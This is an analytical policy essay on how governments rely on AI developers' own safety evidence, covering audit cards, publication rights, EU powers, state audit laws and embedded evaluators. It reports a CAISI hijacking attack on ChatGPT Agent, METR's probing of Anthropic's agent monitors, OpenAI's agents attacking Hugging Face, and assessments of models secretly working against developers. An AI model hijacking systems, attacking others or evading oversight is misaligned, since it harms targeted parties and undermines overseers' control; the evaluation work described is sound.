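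### What made the dependence safe or dangerous

Companies supplied most of the safety evidence in both cases, as they do for products that have caused no scandal. The amount of company evidence is therefore a poor guide to whether an official assessment is sound.

It mattered more whether officials and readers could see whose judgement they were relying on. Readers of the 2000 paper could not allow for Monsanto's interest because its employees were not listed as authors. Greiser could not tell that BfR's criticisms came from the companies. If BfR had put the copied ratings in quotation marks, they would have been no more accurate, but another scientist would have known to check them.

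Assumptions that seemed too ordinary to test were dangerous. Officials accepted that pilots would respond to a false MCAS activation within four seconds, though they could have measured the response time in a simulator with all the alarms sounding. Further calculations based on the four-second figure could not reveal that it was wrong.

Officials also need enough expertise to use what companies give them. BfR could recalculate the mouse results because it employed people who understood the statistics. The FAA had so few specialists that it often had to rely on Boeing to identify which features deserved attention. Kaurov and Oreskes warn that the US Environmental Protection Agency could lose expertise too. In 2025 the government planned to lay off more than 3,700 of the agency's employees and dismantle its research office. An agency without toxicologists would have to put more trust in published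 reviews like the one Monsanto helped to write.

Prescribed test methods limit a company's freedom to choose an easy test. Pesticide studies for regulators follow international protocols and record-keeping rules called good laboratory practice. American officials introduced those rules in the late 1970s after widespread fraud in safety testing. The rules make it harder to invent data, but they can also bias an assessment in companies' favour. The 58 ratings that BfR copied used a scale devised by scientists including an employee of the chemical company BASF. On that scale, only a study that follows good laboratory practice can earn the top grade, and most academic studies do not follow it, even when well designed.

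Companies have a reason to send officials evidence when those officials can refuse approval. A pesticide company that leaves out a required test risks losing a market. The FAA had the same power over Boeing but approved the 737 MAX on incomplete information. Grounding the aircraft in March 2019 let the FAA insist on changes, and it did not allow passenger flights again until Boeing had altered MCAS to compare two sensors and pilots had received simulator training.

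### Where AI differs

Boeing and Monsanto had to give officials some evidence to get approval, but most government assessments of AI do not decide whether to approve a model. Although the American government briefly blocked Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, UK AISI cannot keep a model off the market by refusing to pass it. If a developer withholds a model or an unfavourable result, the institute has less to publish and the developer can still launch.

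Test standards for AI are also much less settled. A mouse study from 1995 and one from 2015 can follow nearly the same protocol, whereas UK AISI had to build a harder cyber range within months of a model solving an earlier one. In November 2026, the American centre was still consulting on a draft guide to measuring uplift. Without an agreed method, officials and developers both have trouble showing whether a developer chose an easy test.

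AI assessment is ahead of pesticide assessment in one respect, because UK AISI runs its own tests. Its results on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour pointed in the opposite direction from OpenAI's. BfR could reinterpret the companies' mouse studies but could not order new ones.

System cards at least name the developer, but they usually omit the data behind its conclusions. When IARC challenged BfR's statistics, BfR could redo them because it had the tumour counts. The International AI Safety Report could not have reanalysed Anthropic's uplift study in the same way.

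## How could governments depend less on developers' evidence?

In July 2025 a team from the US centre, then called CAISI, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws looked useless to an attacker at first, but the team combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent to create an attack that worked about half the time. It let an attacker control whatever computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that early access helped the team understand how the product was built. This is OpenAI's own account and it presents the partnership favourably, but a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product.

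A government that refused all help from developers would lose such access, along with the unreleased models, the usage logs and the advice of the people who know the models best, so its assessments would be independent but badly informed.

A more sensible aim is to break the loop where that is easiest. In simplified form, a company tests its model, an official report cites the test, the company cites the report, and a reader counts two sources when there is only one. Better labelling is cheap and can correct the reader's count. Giving officials other evidence to cite is harder and usually takes money, a law or both.

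### A label on each finding

An audit card is a short standard record of who ran an evaluation, what access they had and who could influence the result. An official report could attach one to each of its main findings. For the finding on biological uplift in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the card might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Models without the relevant safeguards helped people substantially more than internet access alone with tasks that stood in for steps towards a biological weapon |
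| Source | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Who designed the study and supplied the models | Anthropic |
| What the report's writers could see | The published card, but not the underlying data |
| What they checked | They compared the result with earlier studies by OpenAI and RAND, which tested older models and found small effects or none |
| Grade | Repetition |
| Developer's interest | Mixed: a finding of danger brings costly safeguards but also suggests a capable model |
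| What the study cannot show | Whether a novice could succeed in a laboratory |
| Later evidence | A trial with 153 novices, published in 2026, found no significant difference in laboratory success |

With this card beside the finding, a legislator would not mistake the finding for the government's own result, and it would be easy to notice if a company quoted it as outside support. The card addresses the last two steps of the loop but not the first two, because the official writers still have only the company's study.

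Several bodies have already set out what such a record should contain. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED asks evaluators to explain what they measured, how, and why the method suits the purpose, and to describe the test conditions well enough for readers to judge how far the result applies elsewhere. Kalkar and colleagues want the record to name the exact version of the system and anything the evaluator left out. They would also require a new review whenever the developer deploys an updated version. Under that rule, nobody could apply UK AISI's results for the pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra to the product on sale without further evidence.

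Developers would have little basis for objecting to the "grade" field, because their own consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, already makes a similar distinction. It separates assessments that confirm how a developer ran its tests from those that examine a safety claim by different methods. The first kind is usually a partial check, while the second can be an independent one.

Cards take staff time to write and keep accurate. The Safety Report's asterisks are the closest thing in use, but its editors apparently never applied them to journal articles. Writing cards for all 1,451 references would waste effort, but they could be limited to the findings that policymakers will quote, perhaps a few dozen in a report of that kind. No law described here requires such cards.

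### Freedom to test and to publish

A researcher who tries to make a chatbot give dangerous answers may break the company's terms of service, and the company can close the account or threaten to sue. A "safe harbour" is a promise or law that protects people who do such research in good faith. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop called for one, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). They pointed out that people who look for flaws in ordinary software already had legal protection, ways to report what they found and sometimes a reward.

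A safe harbour would give official reports more evidence neither arranged nor approved by developers. It would cover only products that the public can use, so evaluators would still lack access to unreleased models and internal logs. It would also need careful drafting, because someone who wants instructions for a weapon can claim to be doing research. In September 2026, two years after the workshop, evaluators were again asking for protection from retaliation.

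Testers who get inside access usually have to sign an agreement in return. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers still cannot tell whether OpenAI would have approved a harsher one.

Evaluators need a right to publish because a developer's veto can make the published reports weaker evidence. In the illustrative figures used earlier, 20% of models have a dangerous capability and a test gives the wrong answer one time in five. If one evaluator must publish whatever it finds, a report of "absent" lowers the chance of danger from 20% to about 6%. If a developer instead invites five honest, competent evaluators and releases a single report, choosing a favourable one if it can, a dangerous model would still produce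 at least one report of "absent" about two times in three. A reader who knows how the developer chose should lower the chance of danger only to about 14%, and a reader who doesn't know will be more reassured than the evidence warrants.

Guaranteeing evaluators the right to publish would stop companies from filtering the evidence before officials see it. But developers now give evaluators access by choice, and some might stop if they had to allow publication. The guarantee would therefore work much better if evaluators also had a right of access.

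### Powers to compel

The European Union has gone furthest in reducing this dependence. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can carry out its own evaluation of the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

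These powers change the second step of the loop, because officials can ask for the raw scores or run another test instead of accepting a system card as written. UK AISI has no such power, which is why a request from the White House was enough to interrupt its access in September.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research before release. Several of the incidents in 2026 happened during training or internal testing, where officials have the least power under the Act and outsiders know the least. Officials also need people who can design a good test, and a company can overwhelm a small staff with documents. Much of what the AI Office learns will be confidential, so the public may still have only the system card.

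The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and calls for those evaluators to have "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice. Outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, and a developer could call all of that appropriate. The AI Office could fix this fairly easily by publishing a definition.

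### Licensed assessors

American states have been writing laws on private evaluators. The usual term in these laws is "independent verification organization", meaning an expert body, licensed or designated by the state, that judges whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the laws and bills as they stood in November 2026. These are the main ones:

| Measure | Stage | What it does |
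|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | Lets evaluators earn a state designation, but obliges no developer to use them |
| California AB 1405 | Companion to SB 813 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Became law July 2026 | Requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Starts a pilot with up to five verification organisations |
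| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Has a state commission study whether such organisations would be useful |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | Would require an assessment every six months by licensed evaluators |

California's designation is useful because it identifies evaluators that have shown expertise, independence and documented methods, which few officials can judge for themselves. But developers can ignore these evaluators, so the law reduces dependence on developers' own evidence only for companies that volunteer to use them.

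Illinois requires developers to submit to an audit, which makes its law the strongest of those already passed, but its wording leaves two weaknesses. First, the developer must "retain" the auditor, so the company being audited does the hiring. Second, the audit covers compliance with the law's own requirements, which include publishing a safety framework. The auditor can find that a developer broke its promises, but a developer that faithfully follows a framework based on a poor threat model could still pass. The FAA's engineers had a similar problem when they relied on the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds.

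Licensing also creates a new way for a company's claim to gain official standing. "Verified by a state-designated organisation" sounds as if the state made the finding, although California will have checked the evaluator, not the model. An audit card would help here too.

### Evaluators inside the companies

While legislators debated audits, some evaluators started working inside developers' offices. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, call this the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. In such an assessment, outsiders have access to a company's systems, staff and documents much as employees do. Inspectors already work on site in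 nuclear power, banking and meat production.

The second embedded assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, expected to spend two days at OpenAI. They noticed gaps in the data and eventually made three visits totaling six days. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They could not query the model involved. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

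Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says that OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments, though they said they had cut nothing else important to their conclusions. They admitted that their drafting, editing and redacting had been influenced by the worry that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting evaluators after the next serious incident. They stood by the findings, and the report did reveal how large the attack had been. Still, the admission shows how a developer can soften a report without asking for any particular change.

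#### The pledges of September

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. He said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to follow Anthropic and spoke of "employee-like access".

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, set out evaluators' own conditions that month in an open letter. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed it. The signatories want evaluators to control their findings, have broad access inside the companies and be safe from retaliation. They also say companies should rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent".

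On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The one-page accord is voluntary and doesn't specify how the reviews should work. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that it was still unsettled who would fund the evaluators, what they would see and whom they would report to. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that money was, as always, part of the problem.

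#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. He wrote that the company had told him, orally and without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post, which adds, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

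OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports its claim that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Wang's case does seem to have been different. She wrote that OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's email, access she said she had once needed for work and could not get the IT staff to remove.

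Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because neither side has published the evidence. OpenAI may have had good grounds. Either way, employees who have watched a colleague lose his job after dealing with METR, and don't know exactly what he did wrong, will be careful about what they tell the next evaluator. Much of the value of having evaluators work inside a company comes from what employees mention unprompted, and a written policy of openness can't easily restore that candor.

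#### Who controls the report

The companies and the evaluators were arguing about publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over the evaluators' reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

Anthropic told Reuters this did not accurately describe all its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. Its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is new to the role, so this exception could matter a good deal. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

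An evaluator who learns how one developer trains its models could pass that knowledge to a rival, even by accident. But outsiders often need the same facts about training to judge the risk. As a compromise, Charnock and colleagues suggest letting the developer redact narrowly defined sensitive material, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether a redaction affects the conclusions. They also recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months.

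#### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of Transluce's agreement in detail.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it separately |
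| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | The scope is narrower than the broad survey that METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

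This is much more than a system card offers. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months, and Transluce can read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce has also promised to report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, details that official reports seldom give about their evidence.

This access is also less than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. As far as she could tell, only two of the four may talk to employees, and Apollo may talk to those OpenAI has approved in advance. These details come from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same article, OpenAI replied that no standards for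 embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which is probably accurate because those commitments are so limited.

As thezvi points out, none of the four covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, although checking this was a main purpose of the original pledge. An assessor could report that the tests for deception are excellent without learning that managers had ignored the results.

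Embedded evaluators can see whether a company's own tests, the starting point for the evidence governments rely on, were any good. The benefit to governments is less certain. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also handles disagreements over access or redactions. Neither the findings nor the disagreements go to a government. Officials will get the same redacted version as everyone else, and not until 2027, because Transluce's work began only in early December. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take particularly serious concerns to a government body as a last resort. A government could make that a condition of citing the reports.

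### Who pays the evaluators?

An evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still be funded by people who profit from the developer's success. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes this criticism of the AI Evaluator Forum. In his account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that pay for evaluation organisations. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that has spent heavily on preventing disasters from AI. He also says that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, was once its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs an evaluator called Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI and worked for one of the charities.

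Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". He also criticizes METR by its own standard. METR tells its staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew every conflict of interest would trust an assessment materially less, and he thinks many people would.

METR says it takes no funding from leading developers, which would mean that OpenAI did not pay for the Hugging Face review, though METR has accepted computing credits. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Bak-Coleman's argument still stands because it concerns indirect ties. He expects defenders to reply that investors have given their shares to charity, or that former employees have sold theirs, and says that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions.

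His evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one in his title. If METR, Transluce and Guidelight all wrote that loss of control over AI is an urgent danger, a reader should not count those as three independent opinions, because the organizations draw on the same donors and the same small pool of people. These ties give much less reason to doubt that METR found holes in Anthropic's monitoring, since Anthropic's engineers could check each one. It is also unclear which way funding would bias the reports. Investors in AI companies would presumably like reassuring reports, while donors who fear catastrophe may prefer alarming ones.

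Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to draw his map of the connections and asks readers to correct mistakes, so anyone who relies on a particular link should check it. But some close ties are real. One lead investigator on the Hugging Face review is married to Paul Christiano, and by METR's own test an audit card for the review should disclose this, even if Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation only afterwards.

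#### Separating the payer from the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluations now happen in two ways, both on the developer's terms. A developer can commission and pay for an evaluation, which creates a conflict of interest. Or it can agree to an evaluation that someone else has to fund, but it may still restrict what the evaluator reports.

Taxpayers could pay instead, as they do for UK AISI. Evaluators would then not need to please customers or donors, but they would depend on politicians, who may provide little money and interfere heavily, as the US centre shows. Kalkar and her co-authors want evaluators to be financially independent of developers without burdening taxpayers. They suggest a common fund, with separate arrangements for collecting the money, selecting qualified evaluators and paying them.

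Developers could easily afford a levy to fund evaluations. A levy of one ten-thousandth on $100 billion of data-centre spending would raise $10 million, as much as the US centre's whole budget. But the levy would achieve little if companies could still choose their evaluators, because the evaluators would have the same reason as before to avoid offending them. The fund would have to assign evaluators to companies and be able to send the same evaluator back after a harsh report. That would make whoever runs the fund the obvious target for lobbying.

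Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes another solution, which German industry found in the nineteenth century. More than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, the beginning of the TÜV organisations that now inspect cars and certify medical devices. An inspector that also insures the boilers loses money if it passes a bad one, so it has a reason to judge them accurately. But boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a premium. Insurance might work for smaller and more frequent harms, such as agents breaking into other companies' systems.

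Illinois could try a version of the fund without waiting for Congress. Its audits don't begin until 2028, and the law requires each developer to hire its own auditor. If legislators amended the law so that the state collected the fees and assigned the auditors, the companies would still pay for the audits but couldn't drop an auditor who found something wrong.
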